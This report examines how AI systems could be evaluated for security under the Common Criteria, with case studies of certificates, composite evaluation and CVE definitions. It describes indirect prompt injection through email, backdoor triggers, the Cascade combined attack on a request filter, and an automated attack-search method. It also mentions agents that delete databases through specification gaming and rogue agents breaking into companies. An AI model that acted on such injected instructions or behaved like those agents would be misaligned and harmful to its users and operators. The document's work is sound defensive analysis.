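# Assessing the security of AI software and hardware: gaps in method and what a standard assessment would need

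## How products are evaluated for security, and what AI systems add

A security assessment checks a system against stated security claims and reaches a reasoned verdict. For conventional computer products, the best-established procedure is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard that licensed laboratories use to evaluate products such as bank card chips, firewalls and operating systems. Laboratories also know how to examine the chips and servers that form part of an AI system. But an AI system also contains a trained model, whose behaviour is learned from data rather than specified in a written design, and there is no settled method for examining such a model.

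Common Criteria (2022) is meant to make the results of independent security evaluations comparable. Agencies of twelve governments, including the American National Security Agency and the British National Cyber Security Centre, jointly hold its copyright. It covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of assets, meaning their protection against disclosure, tampering and loss of use. A companion document, the Common Evaluation Methodology, sets out what the evaluator has to do at each step.

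### From security target to certificate

In June 2023 TrustCB, a Dutch certification body, certified a Qualcomm security processor, an isolated unit inside the Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1 phone chip. The public entry lists the exact version (5.5), the laboratory that examined it (Riscure) and a code for the depth of the examination, "EAL4 + ALC_DVS.2 and AVA_VAN.5". Certification bodies issue this kind of certificate at the end of a fixed sequence of steps.

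The vendor first defines the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration that the assessment covers. The target can be a whole product, part of one, or several products together. Everything else belongs to the operational environment, and nobody may present an evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. The Qualcomm certificate covers only the security unit, so it supports no conclusion about the rest of the phone.

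Next the vendor writes the security target, the document against which the laboratory will judge the product. It lists the assets to be protected, the threats to them, and the assumptions on which the product's security depends. For a security processor, a threat might be a thief who has the phone and tries to read out a secret key, and an assumption might be that the factory loads the keys on secure premises. The vendor uses these to derive functional requirements, which specify what the product must do, and assurance requirements, which specify the evidence needed to support the claim that it does so. A security target can also declare conformity with a protection profile, which is a reusable set of security requirements for a class of products.

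The laboratory evaluates the security target before it evaluates the product. It first checks sufficiency, which is whether the product would stop the threats if it did everything the vendor claims. A product cannot pass with a security target that fails this evaluation. The laboratory then checks correctness, which is whether the product does what the vendor claims.

At level EAL4, the evaluators read a complete description of the product's interfaces, its modular design and its implementation, which is source code for software or circuit layout for a chip. They check how the developer controls versions, protects the development site and delivers the product. They repeat a sample of the developer's tests and add their own. Then they try to break in. The effort required of them depends on the attack potential the product must withstand, which is a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access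 and equipment an attack takes.

A product passes only if it meets every assurance requirement in its security target; otherwise it fails, and there is no graded score. The laboratory explains its reasons in a technical report for the authority that runs the evaluation scheme. A certification body may then inspect the work and issue a certificate, but the standard itself does not cover this step.

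A Common Criteria evaluation gives buyers only a narrow assurance. They have to check for themselves that the threats in the security target are the ones they face, that their premises and networks match its assumptions, and that their staff install and run the product according to the vendor's guidance. If any of these conditions fails, they can no longer rely on the assurance.

Evaluation results can also become outdated. When somebody finds a new flaw in a certified product, the developer can repair the product or rewrite the security target so that the flaw falls out of scope, which is worse for the buyer. In both cases the old result may no longer hold, and the product must be re-evaluated to keep its assurance. TrustCB lists an Infineon chip family that passed at EAL6 in June 2023 and whose certificate was replaced by a new one in August 2024. Some certificates carry an end date from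 the start. The public certificate database sec-certs (*Comparing certificates*) lists an American certificate for version 8.3p5 of SailPoint's IdentityIQ software that runs for two years and a Malaysian one for version 8.2 of a program named Vidcall that runs for five.

### What the assurance levels grade

The "EAL4" in the Qualcomm entry is an assurance level, a grade for how deeply a laboratory examined the product. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels in its part on ready-made packages of requirements. ISO/IEC published a second edition of that part, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in April 2026. The names of the top two levels in the table follow the final draft of that edition, ISO/IEC (2025).

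| Level | Name | What the laboratory examines in addition | Vulnerability testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The product as sold, a basic specification and the manuals | Publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design, the developer's own test results | Basic attack potential |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, controls at the development site | Basic attack potential |
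| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design and the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic attack potential |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design in a notation with fixed rules | Moderate attack potential |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security policy | High attack potential |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal specification and design, a complete repeat of the tests | High attack potential |

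Evaluation costs more at higher levels. A laboratory can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. EAL4 is likely the highest level a vendor can afford for an existing product line. A product that reaches EAL5 was probably designed with that goal from the start.

A level is not a grade for security. EAL7 requires more proof about the design than EAL6, but both include the same vulnerability analysis, so EAL7 does not test against a stronger attacker. Vendors may also add single requirements to a level, as the plus sign in the Qualcomm entry shows. The addition there was AVA_VAN.5, so the unit went through the document review of EAL4 but the vulnerability analysis of EAL6 and EAL7. Its vulnerability analysis was therefore more demanding than that of a product with a plain EAL5.

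### Penetration tests, code audits and audits of organisations

Vendors use the phrase "independently audited" for several exercises that have little in common with a Common Criteria evaluation. One is a penetration test, in which a company hires specialists to break into a running system, usually over some days or weeks, and report what they managed to do. A Common Criteria evaluation also includes penetration testing, but ties it to written claims and to an attacker of stated strength. A stand-alone test often has neither, in which case a clean report means only that the team found nothing in the time it had.

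Code auditors read a program's source code, by eye or with analysis tools, and look for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. They can find flaws that an outsider might need months to discover, but they learn much less about how the customer has configured the program. Auditing an AI system's code has a more serious limit, because most of what a model does is not specified there.

Other audits examine an organisation. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, the arrangements by which a company identifies its risks, chooses controls and keeps improving them. SOC 2 is an American report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, either at one date (Type 1) or over a period of months (Type 2). Customers can use both to learn about matters such as who can enter the server room and what happens after a break-in. The Common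 Criteria leaves out most administrative measures of this kind. But an AI company can have an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report that found no problems, and still sell a chatbot that follows an attacker's instructions, because neither document depends on how the chatbot behaves under attack.

### The layers of an AI system

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads their email, drafts replies and books meetings. The assistant's behaviour starts with training data, mostly text that the model's developer gathered. Training code turns the data into model weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Serving software loads the weights, passes each request to the model and returns the answer. Connected tools let the model act on the mailbox and calendar. The heavy computation runs on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs. Each accelerator has its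 own firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. The accelerators are housed in a data centre, which has its own doors, staff, power supply and network.

The company may control none of this except the mailbox and calendar settings. The model can come from one supplier and the computing service from another, which bought the chips from a third.

Much of the system is familiar to security specialists. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), written by researchers at Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, classes a flaw as an AI vulnerability if it exists only because the system uses AI, and as an ordinary software flaw if it would exist anyway. By this rule, a memory error in the serving software and a firmware bug are both ordinary, and existing kinds of evaluation can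 help with both. Those methods are not enough for the data and the weights. For example, reading the assistant's source code would not reveal that it obeys instructions in a stranger's email, since no line of code tells it to.

Models can degrade over time, and the same researchers describe periodic retraining as a normal part of maintenance. Because retraining changes the weights, each retrained model would presumably count as a new version under the Common Criteria, and the old version's certificate would not cover it.

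### The main families of attack

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, maintains a classification of attacks on machine learning. The newest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), appeared as a draft, Special Publication 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft uses the term "SI systems" for AI systems because a presidential order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In its announcement, NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on agents, which are AI systems that act through tools as the email assistant does, and pointed to a new index of attacks on them.

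The draft builds on the March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which already names the broad families of attacks. The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goal, and the attacker's access and knowledge.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model makes a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs, and altered images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into the oncoming lane. Neither mistake came from a bug in the code that a programmer could have repaired.

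Prompt injection means placing instructions in a language model's input to divert it from its intended use. Sometimes the user types them, for instance to bypass a chatbot's restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, someone else plants them and the user is the victim. For example, a stranger might send an employee an email containing instructions for the employee's AI assistant, which might then forward a confidential document.

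Poisoning is tampering with training data or with a model so that it later misbehaves. A spammer who floods a mail provider with false "not spam" reports poisons the data for the provider's next filter. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a face recognition system with a backdoor might admit any stranger who wears a particular pair of glasses but otherwise work correctly. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this unless the test pictures included someone wearing those glasses.

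Extraction is the theft of data or of the model. An attacker might get a chatbot to repeat a private person's phone number from its training data. A competitor might ask a model many questions and train a copy on the answers. A thief who breaks into the server can take the model's weights directly. This last attack is a conventional computer break-in, and defending against it means securing the serving software, the hardware and the data centre.

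These families do not translate directly into claims that a laboratory could test. Vassilev and colleagues group attacks on generative AI mainly by the attacker's goal: loss of availability, loss of integrity, loss of privacy, and misuse, in which the attacker gets the model to do what its operator forbids. Prompt injection appears under all four, so "resists prompt injection" is too vague for a security target. The claim would have to name the attacker's goal, such as leaking a document, producing a false summary or getting a forbidden answer.

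Misuse also fits poorly into the conventional trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability, because the attacker may be a paying customer and the harm may fall on people who have nothing to do with the system. The 2025 edition of the taxonomy considers components from the data through the model to the software around it, but not accelerators or data centres, so an assessor who used it as a checklist would leave out the hardware.

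### Security, safety and hacking ability

The email assistant has a security flaw if a stranger can make it leak a document. If it gives bad medical advice to an employee who asks in good faith, the failure is one of safety in the general sense, because nobody has attacked anything. A test of whether it could break into another company's computers on somebody's orders would measure its hacking ability. News reports and company statements often treat these as the same thing.

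NIST mostly separates attacks from other failures. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants, also distinguishes cyberattacks on AI systems from harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. However, the taxonomy counts misuse as a type of attack.

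Agents blur the border further. In the Federal Register (2026) of 8 January, NIST invited comments on three risks from the models inside agents. Two are familiar, attacks through hostile data and models with deliberately planted backdoors. The third is that a model nobody has tampered with may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability by its own behaviour, for example through specification gaming, where it follows its instructions literally but in a way nobody intended. An agent that deletes a database to make an error message disappear has made the data unavailable without any attacker. The Common Criteria could accommodate this risk, since its examples of threat agents include users who make honest errors, and even accidents. But a laboratory would need a different kind of test, because attack potential grades an adversary's effort and this risk involves no adversary.

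Tests of hacking ability are easier to distinguish from security evaluations, although they too are called "cybersecurity assessments". Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for testing whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. An executive order of 2 June had set the deadline, and rogue agents had broken into real companies in the weeks before the framework was completed. The laboratories that develop the models may decline to take part. A result under this framework is little evidence of whether a model can withstand attack, because a model that is poor at hacking may still give its owner's emails to a stranger who asks for them, and one that is good at hacking may be well defended.

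### Many requirements, few agreed checks

Many documents describe what can go wrong with AI systems and what their owners should do about it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology report, which covers material collected up to February 2024, found 72 risk assessments related to AI and another 28 publications connected with government or industry bodies. It concluded that none of these evaluated the AI-specific risks comprehensively at every stage of the life cycle. More documents have appeared since then. NIST's request of January 2026 alone drew over 80 substantive comments, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). NIST had asked, among other things, whether existing frameworks need new assessment methods for agents, and the leading advice in the filings was to extend the existing regime rather than build another.

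In principle, the Common Criteria would be simple to extend to AI systems, because the target of evaluation can be almost anything, even a technology that will never become a product. A vendor could already write a security target for the email assistant, but evaluating the assistant against it would be harder. Evaluators of a chip can draw on general procedures and long experience with similar chips, while for a trained model they so far have mainly terminology. NIST intends the taxonomy of Hamin and colleagues to inform future guides for assessing the security of AI systems.

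They would also lack an acceptance criterion, the rule for deciding which test results count as a pass. Suppose the assistant leaks a document in two of every thousand attempts. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on how much risk is tolerable, because that depends on the application. This is reasonable for a taxonomy, but a laboratory needs a threshold to decide whether that leak rate passes. Common Criteria includes a warning that unsuitable methods or inappropriate products can make an evaluation's results meaningless.

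Even a good method might not produce the kind of verdict buyers are used to. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update AI systems. The Qualcomm certificate, by contrast, applies to version 5.5 and the attacks the laboratory tried in 2023. If NIST is right, anyone assessing the email assistant would have to judge the monitoring and updates as well as the model, and no agreed procedure for this exists.

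## What is assessed: the boundary of an AI system, and whether verdicts on its parts add up

The Qualcomm certificate names one version of one security processor, so a buyer knows which product the laboratory examined. An assessor of the email assistant would have to identify it just as exactly, and would first have to decide what counts as part of it.

In the Common Criteria, the target of evaluation can include the guidance for using a product as well as its software, firmware and hardware, because many products have settings that can undo their protection. An operating system, for example, can be set to accept or refuse remote connections. The vendor can use the manual to limit customers to one configuration, or to a few whose differences do not affect security. Every configuration the manual allows is part of the target and must meet all the requirements. The evaluation does not cover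 any other settings a customer chooses.

The security target also has to state a physical boundary, which determines which files or devices the evaluation covers, and a logical boundary, which determines which functions it covers. A customer can therefore receive a product with functions that the evaluation did not cover.

### Configurations, updates and owners

A provider can serve the same weights in many configurations. One customer might get an assistant with a content filter, a long set of standing instructions and access to the calendar, while another might get it with no filter and access to the whole mailbox. Just ten on/off settings make 1,024 combinations.

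A vendor of ordinary software can often argue from the code that most settings don't affect security. That argument is much harder to make for a model, because its standing instructions are part of the text it processes, and rewording them may make it more or less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email. The evaluator would have to test each combination of settings, or the vendor would have to forbid all but a few. Many customers would probably ignore the ban, since they bought the assistant to adapt it to their own work.

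Providers of hosted models can also replace the weights, adjust the filter or rewrite the standing instructions without notice, while the name of the service stays the same. A customer who installs software can at least check the file. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022), which concerns a toolkit for building AI models, lists a SHA-256 value for each installation file. This value is a digital fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. The user of a hosted model has no file to check. The provider could publish fingerprints of the weights, instructions and filter, but the customer would still need evidence that the servers were running those versions. Attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report on its software, might supply some of that evidence.

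Ownership also complicates the boundary. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on compound AI systems, which combine several models with databases and software tools. It lists six parties with a stake in such a system: the chip manufacturer, the owner of the computing platform, the owner of the training data, the owner of the model, the developers of the other software, and the users whose data the system processes. These parties have reasons to distrust one another. A cloud company's administrators may have privileged access to the machine that runs another party's model, and the model's owner also has to worry about other customers' programs on that machine.

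To assess the whole assistant, an assessor would need design documents from the chip manufacturer and training records from the model's developer. A contract with the company that sells the assistant may not entitle the assessor to either. The vendor can avoid this problem by drawing the boundary around what it owns and listing everything else as an assumption. The Common Criteria permits this, and the draft European standard prEN 18282 likewise leaves out conventional infrastructure. The resulting certificate can be accurate but cover little of what worries the buyer.

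### The MindSpore certificate

MindSpore is Huawei's open-source toolkit for training and running AI models. In April 2022 TÜV Rheinland Nederland, then the certification body of the Dutch scheme, certified version 1.2 at EAL2 with the addition of ALC_FLR.2, which covers the developer's procedures for handling reports of flaws. The MindSpore project announced that its product was the "World's First Trustworthy AI Framework" to receive such a certificate.

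The certificate covers much less than that headline suggests. Huawei claimed that the toolkit can generate adversarial examples and that it can harden computer-vision models against them by retraining the models on altered images. *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) lists training a model and running a trained one as out of scope, though these are the two things most people would use the toolkit for.

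Huawei names a single threat, an attacker who alters an image so that a person would notice nothing but the model would misclassify it. The assumptions then exclude most other attacks:

- The computers are configured so that attackers cannot reach the data on them, physically or over the network.
- The programmer uses the hardening tools properly and trains on a trusted dataset.
- The finished application checks the format of its inputs.
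- Nobody retrains the model while it is in use.

The evaluation therefore excludes poisoned data, stolen weights and hardware attacks. It also excludes Python and its libraries, Nvidia's CUDA software, the operating system and the processors. The package also contains tools for measuring how much private training data a model leaks, but neither claim covers them. Huawei adds that the evaluation was about hardening in general, "not the individual models themselves".

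The Common Criteria catalogue of functional requirements had no class for AI, so Huawei wrote one, in which the vendor fills in the attack or defence technique, the kinds of model and the target accuracy. Huawei did not use a protection profile, which an independent group of buyers or experts can write. According to the MindSpore project, Huawei set the security objectives together with the laboratory, SGS Brightsight in Delft, so the claims did not come from such a group.

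Huawei also set the pass marks for hardening, at 80% of the scores its own hardened models had achieved. The table shows three of these tests. LeNet5 and ResNet50 are standard image-recognition networks, and the attacks alter each image either in one step or in five smaller ones.

| Model and images | Attack | Accuracy under attack before hardening | Accuracy under attack after hardening | Pass mark |
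|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | Five steps | 11.52% | 93.93% | 75.14% |
| ResNet50, small photographs | One step | 15.98% | 60.41% | 48.33% |
| ResNet50, small photographs | Five steps | 0% | 43.55% | 34.84% |

Under the last pass mark, a hardened model could misclassify almost two thirds of the attacked photographs and still pass. Hardening against the five-step attack also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 94.93% to 83.49%, and 66.79% would have been enough to pass. These thresholds are reasonable for checking that the tool works roughly as it did for Huawei, but meeting them doesn't show that a model is accurate enough for a particular use, such as reading road signs.

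Brown and colleagues report that the evaluators repeated all of Huawei's tests. They also checked the version number and tried the toolkit's adversarial examples on other models. For the penetration test, they used adversarial examples made with other toolkits to attack models that the toolkit had hardened. Testing took six weeks and covered only software, with no physical tests. The evaluators found no exploitable vulnerabilities, and every assurance requirement received the verdict "Pass".

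The report ends by advising customers to decide for themselves when the toolkit needs a re-assessment, since attack methods evolve, and to ask the certificate's sponsor, Huawei, for one.

A buyer can infer from the certificate that version 1.2 of the hardening tools does roughly what Huawei claims on standard test images, that Huawei has a procedure for dealing with reported flaws, and that a competent laboratory looked for weaknesses for six weeks without finding an exploitable one. The certificate does not show that a model built with MindSpore is secure, even after hardening, because no evaluator has seen that model. It also doesn't support conclusions about language models, backdoors or later versions. Its findings depend on the assumption that the dataset is trusted, which may not hold for a buyer who trains on images collected from the open web.

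### Later certificates

Huawei obtained a certificate for MindSpore 1.9 in April 2024, this time at EAL4 with the same addition. *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024) lists the same two security functions, the same exclusions and again six weeks of testing. The threat and assumptions in Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) are essentially the same as in the earlier document, and the pass marks in the table above are identical.

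The higher level does not mean that hardened models resist attack better. Huawei justifies EAL4 on the grounds that the toolkit's users are "security-aware" developers, so the certificate was not meant to reassure people who only use the finished application.

The sec-certs database entry *Huawei MindSpore 1.9* lists the certificate as valid until 15 April 2029, five years after its issue. Brown repeats the advice that customers should set their own date for re-assessment. A customer who relied on the expiry date alone could trust tests that predate several years of new attacks.

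Other schemes assess a service instead of a product version. In an undated account, the MindSpore project reports that Huawei's cloud service for reading text in images passed AIC4, a set of criteria for AI cloud services. One model in such a service, which finds the text in an image, was only 66% accurate under attack, and the team's new methods recognised adversarial examples with over 95% accuracy. These percentages measure different things, so they do not show that the model's accuracy under attack rose to 95%. This kind of assessment at least covers a system that customers use, including its model, whereas the MindSpore certificates cover a tool for making models.

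### "Each part passed, so the whole is secure"

Suppose that the email assistant's accelerator, serving software, model and mailbox connection had each passed an evaluation. Each verdict would be conditional: if the assumptions in the security target hold, the part meets its claims. To conclude that the assistant as a whole is secure, its owner would need four further premises:

1. The parts in use are the versions and configurations that the laboratories examined.
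2. Every assumption behind one part's verdict is true of the other parts and of the site.
3. The connections between the parts give an attacker no route that the separate evaluations left out.
4. The claims about the parts, taken together, rule out the harm that the owner fears.

An unannounced update by any supplier is enough to make the premise about versions false.

The premise about claims can fail even when no part is defective. Suppose the laboratories confirmed that the accelerator keeps customers' data apart, that the serving software admits only registered users, and that the mailbox opens only to authorised accounts. A stranger's email then gets the assistant to forward a confidential document. The assistant has an authorised account and is working for a registered user, so all three claims remain true. If the model's evaluation covered only requests typed by users, its claims do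 too, and all four certificates remain valid despite the leak.

To support the premise about connections, Banerjee and colleagues cite an attack by Carlini on a language model trained with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training record can influence the model. The model leaked training data once it was part of a larger system. The attack did not require a faulty chip or a software bug. The privacy limit applied to the model's training, but the rest of the system gave the attacker another way to get the data.

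Most of the survey bears on the premise about assumptions. Many assistants look up documents in a database before they answer, so an attacker who can add false documents can make the assistants spread misinformation. A company whose administrators control every entry might reasonably leave this attacker out of the model's test. But if a flaw in the software around the database lets outsiders insert entries, they can carry out the attack that the test left out. The survey lists a published flaw of this type in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such systems.

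Hardware can have the same effect. A developer might test how easily outsiders can copy a model, assuming they do not know its internal structure. But researchers have inferred the structure of models from the activity of the hardware that runs them, which makes copying easier. Even if the test was sound, its result applies only to attackers who lack that knowledge.

Judging how serious a hardware weakness is can also require knowledge of the model. A few random memory errors may do no harm in a model with billions of weights, so someone assessing only the memory chips might rate the weakness as minor. But analysis of the model can reveal which few bits matter most, and an attacker able to change those could do serious damage.

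### How strong the evidence for combined attacks is

The survey's combined attacks are mostly inferred from published attacks on single layers. They show that verdicts on the parts may not hold for the whole system, but not how often this happens in deployed systems. Largely the same team followed the survey with a proof of concept, *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026). It combined a software flaw, a hardware fault and an adversarial prompt against a system that filters users' requests, and estimated that the combination would succeed in 57% to 77% of cases.

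In tests under normal conditions, the filter blocked 63% of the harmful requests that the model had failed to refuse. That result holds only if the software and memory the filter runs on are intact. An assessor who reported the 63% without this condition would overstate the protection.

The estimate of 57% to 77% also needs some caution. Banerjee and colleagues multiplied three rates. They took the success rate of the hardware fault, 97.3% or 99.3%, from earlier papers. In their own tests, the filter then failed 72% to 94% of the time, depending on the variant, and the adversarial prompt succeeded against the model 82% of the time. The lowest combination is 0.973 × 0.72 × 0.82, or about 57%.

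Multiplying is correct only if the steps do not influence one another, and the calculation includes no rate for the software flaw. The attacker also has to know the system's layout and run programs on the same physical machine. The experiment is good evidence that safeguards in different layers can fail together, but it does not measure the success rate for any product, partly because its figure for the whole is calculated from figures for the parts.

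The same work contains a search method that an assessor could adapt. The user enters the system's layout and the attacker's goal and initial access. A language model then picks candidates from a collection that includes 100 papers on attacks against models and 100 published software flaws. The program tries combinations of these candidates until one succeeds or time runs out.

The method allows for attackers who gain more access during an attack. Someone who starts as an ordinary remote user may get an administrator's rights through one flaw and then attack the hardware. A model tested only against remote users could therefore be exposed to a much stronger attacker once another part has failed. A search that found nothing would be weak evidence of security, because it covers only weaknesses that somebody has already collected.

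### Composite evaluation of smart cards

Smart card manufacturers have a simpler version of the same problem. One company makes the chip, another may write the operating system, and a third may supply the applications. Evaluating the same chip again for every card that contains it would be wasteful, so under the Common Criteria, laboratories can reuse the chip's results in a composite evaluation. They don't treat those results as a verdict on the whole card.

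A laboratory evaluates the chip first. Its full technical report usually contains trade secrets, so it prepares a separate report for the composite evaluation that follows, describing the attack paths it considered, the tests it ran and how effective the chip's countermeasures were. The developer of the card's software receives the chip's security target and other information about using the chip securely, since some of the chip's protections work only if the software configures or activates them. Evaluators then examine the software on the finished card against a new security target that lists the assets of the whole card.

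Two rules prevent gaps between the evaluations. The software may not rely on any chip function that the chip's evaluation did not cover, and the chip's assurance level must be at least as high as the level sought for the card. The verdict then applies to the entire card, which evaluators can test against attackers with high attack potential.

The Common Criteria also has a technique for combining two products that have already passed separately, in which the laboratory evaluates only how they interact. This is closer to adding up certificates, but the standard limits the resulting assurance to attackers with enhanced-basic potential, two steps lower on the scale.

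Both techniques require a layered design, in which the upper part uses the lower part but does not modify it, and the lower part does not depend on the upper. The Common Criteria describes two other arrangements but provides no evaluation technique for either. In a network arrangement, two parts serve each other over a defined channel and must not influence each other in any other way. In an embedded arrangement, one part sits inside another, usually without separation, so each may bypass or alter the other's protection.

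The email assistant has elements of all three arrangements. The model runs on serving software, which runs on an accelerator, so these parts are roughly layered, at least while the model has no tool that could change the software beneath it. The model and the mailbox form a network arrangement, in which the model sends commands and the mailbox returns messages. Closing every other channel would not stop a prompt injection, because it arrives in an ordinary message over the permitted channel. The company's instructions and the stranger's email are both text in the model's input, with no reliable separation between them, which resembles the embedded arrangement. Composite evaluation could therefore be extended most easily to the lower layers, while the connection between the model and its tools would need a new technique.

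### What a composite report on an AI system would record

An equivalent of the smart card report would have to record, for the next evaluator, what each laboratory examined and what it assumed. For the email assistant, it might contain the following.

| Part | What its own evaluation would pass on | What remains to be checked on the assembled assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and firmware | Versions examined, attacks tried, protections that the operator must switch on | Whether the operator has switched them on, and who else uses the machine |
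| Serving software | Functions examined, known flaws that remain, access rights needed | Whether the assistant relies on functions that nobody examined |
| Model | Fingerprint of the weights, instructions and filter used in the tests, attack success rates, assumptions about who can write to the input | Whether strangers can write to the input, and how the model withstands the same attacks with its real tools connected |
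| Mailbox, calendar and documents | Who can add content, what each tool can do, which actions need a person's approval | Whether hostile content in one tool can trigger an action in another |

The report would also need a list that matches every assumption to the part or person responsible for making it true. If the model's evaluators assumed that memory was free of tampering, the list would cite the accelerator test that supports this assumption, or mark it as unconfirmed. The list would also show which verdicts a change affects. A firmware update would require rechecking the memory assumption and every verdict that depends on it, but might not affect the tests of the mailbox connection.

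Some of these checks could be automated. In their survey, Banerjee and colleagues propose that devices carry a description of their own defences and that other software verify it during attestation. The program that distributes work across a data centre could then send sensitive tasks only to machines with the required protections. This would help when a provider moves the assistant between machines during the day, because a single inspection cannot account for those moves.

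Getting the information may be the hardest part. The Common Criteria specifies what each developer and evaluator in a composite evaluation must hand over, because later work may be impossible without it. It also recognises a separate role, the integrator, for whoever puts the parts together. For the email assistant, the integrator may well be the company that connected a rented model to its own mailboxes. That company would normally have no right to see the results of attacks tested by the chip maker or the model developer. Unless a contract or certification scheme required the suppliers to share those results, the company's assessor would have to mark most of the assumptions as unconfirmed.

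## What counts as a vulnerability in a trained model

A composite report on the email assistant would have to list its known vulnerabilities. This is routine for the serving software, because the security industry has an agreed definition of a vulnerability and a public register of them. Both come from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, an international effort that assigns numbers to publicly disclosed security flaws so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same flaw.

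The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a particular product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A bug in the serving software that lets one customer read another's requests would qualify, since customers expect their requests to stay private.

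Such a bug also has a cause that an engineer can find and remove. The definition doesn't require this, and a flaw can get a number before it has a fix, but in practice the register relies on there being such a cause. Every record must give the flaw's type or cause, and the people who assign numbers are supposed to consider whether a vendor could fix two problems independently when deciding whether to count them separately. Trained models often fit the definition but not this practice.

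### Five hard cases

An adversarial example such as the misread stop sign violates at least the unwritten policy that a car should obey road signs. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* treats such attacks as a property of machine learning in general. It argues that the model is applying its parameters as trained, and that any vulnerability lies in the application that failed to detect or limit hostile inputs. NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a website's database query. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the website, which passed the query on unchecked.

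Programmers can prevent SQL injection with well-known techniques that keep commands separate from the text users type, but they have no equally reliable way to screen out images altered to fool the model. Hardening the model helps only partly, as Huawei's own MindSpore tests showed, so vendors cannot ship an update that removes this exploitable weakness.

Prompt injection is a clearer violation when a stranger's email makes the assistant forward a confidential document. Cisco, the network equipment company, attributes the difficulty to the lack of separation between instructions and data. The public catalogue of weakness types lists the resulting mistake as CWE-1427. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces that entry with an example that has both a number and a fix. In that case, GitLab, a platform for software projects, disclosed in February 2025 that an attacker could use prompt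 injection to read the contents of a private issue, and listed the versions without the flaw.

It is less obvious whether such a flaw belongs to the application or to the model. The CVE rules contain a test for shared components. If a component can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number; otherwise, a single number covers the problem. The developer of the email assistant could have required an employee to approve every outgoing message, which suggests that the flaw belongs to the assistant. A product that has to act on strangers' messages without approval would be a harder case, because there may be no secure way to build it on today's models.

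A chatbot that repeats a private person's phone number breaches confidentiality without malfunctioning. NVIDIA regards this too as expected behaviour, which the surrounding system should handle through differential privacy or query monitoring. But the usual form of differential privacy is applied during training, so a company that receives the finished weights cannot add it. NVIDIA also asks whether an issue is unique to one model, since a vulnerability number that only restates a weakness of all models is not useful. Memorisation in general fails this test, but one person's phone number in one model's weights arguably passes, because customers could respond by switching to another version.

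The face recognition system that admits anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses comes closest to a conventional vulnerability, because somebody tampered with it and the compromised weights are a specific file that customers can replace. NVIDIA accepts that deliberate backdoors may deserve CVE numbers, and the CVE rules permit this for products that someone has modified to be malicious. However, tampering is hard to prove. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) notes that even finding an input that triggers the behaviour may not show that anyone planted it.

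Finally, an agent may delete a database to clear an error message, with no attacker involved. Under the CVE definition this is not a vulnerability, because nobody has exploited anything. Some researchers would register it anyway. Pispa and Halunen (2024), in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, grade effects on a seven-step scale that runs from a system working correctly to one acting out of bounds under an attacker's direction, with unintended actions that nobody directs in between. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a separate process for reporting flaws, whether or not there is an attacker. This seems the better solution, because a security laboratory could not complete an assessment if it had to count every wrong answer. However, an accuracy defect can become a vulnerability, for example when a smuggler learns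 that a luggage scanner overlooks ceramic knives.

These cases suggest a definition that keeps the attacker and the policy but doesn't depend on a single cause or a complete fix. A vulnerability in a trained model is a reproducible behaviour of an identified model, in a stated configuration, that an attacker with stated access can use to violate a stated policy. "Reproducible" means that the behaviour recurs at a measurable rate, though not necessarily every time. Under this definition, a vendor who states no policy has no vulnerabilities, so an assessor would have to add the policies that users can reasonably take for granted, as the CVE definition does.

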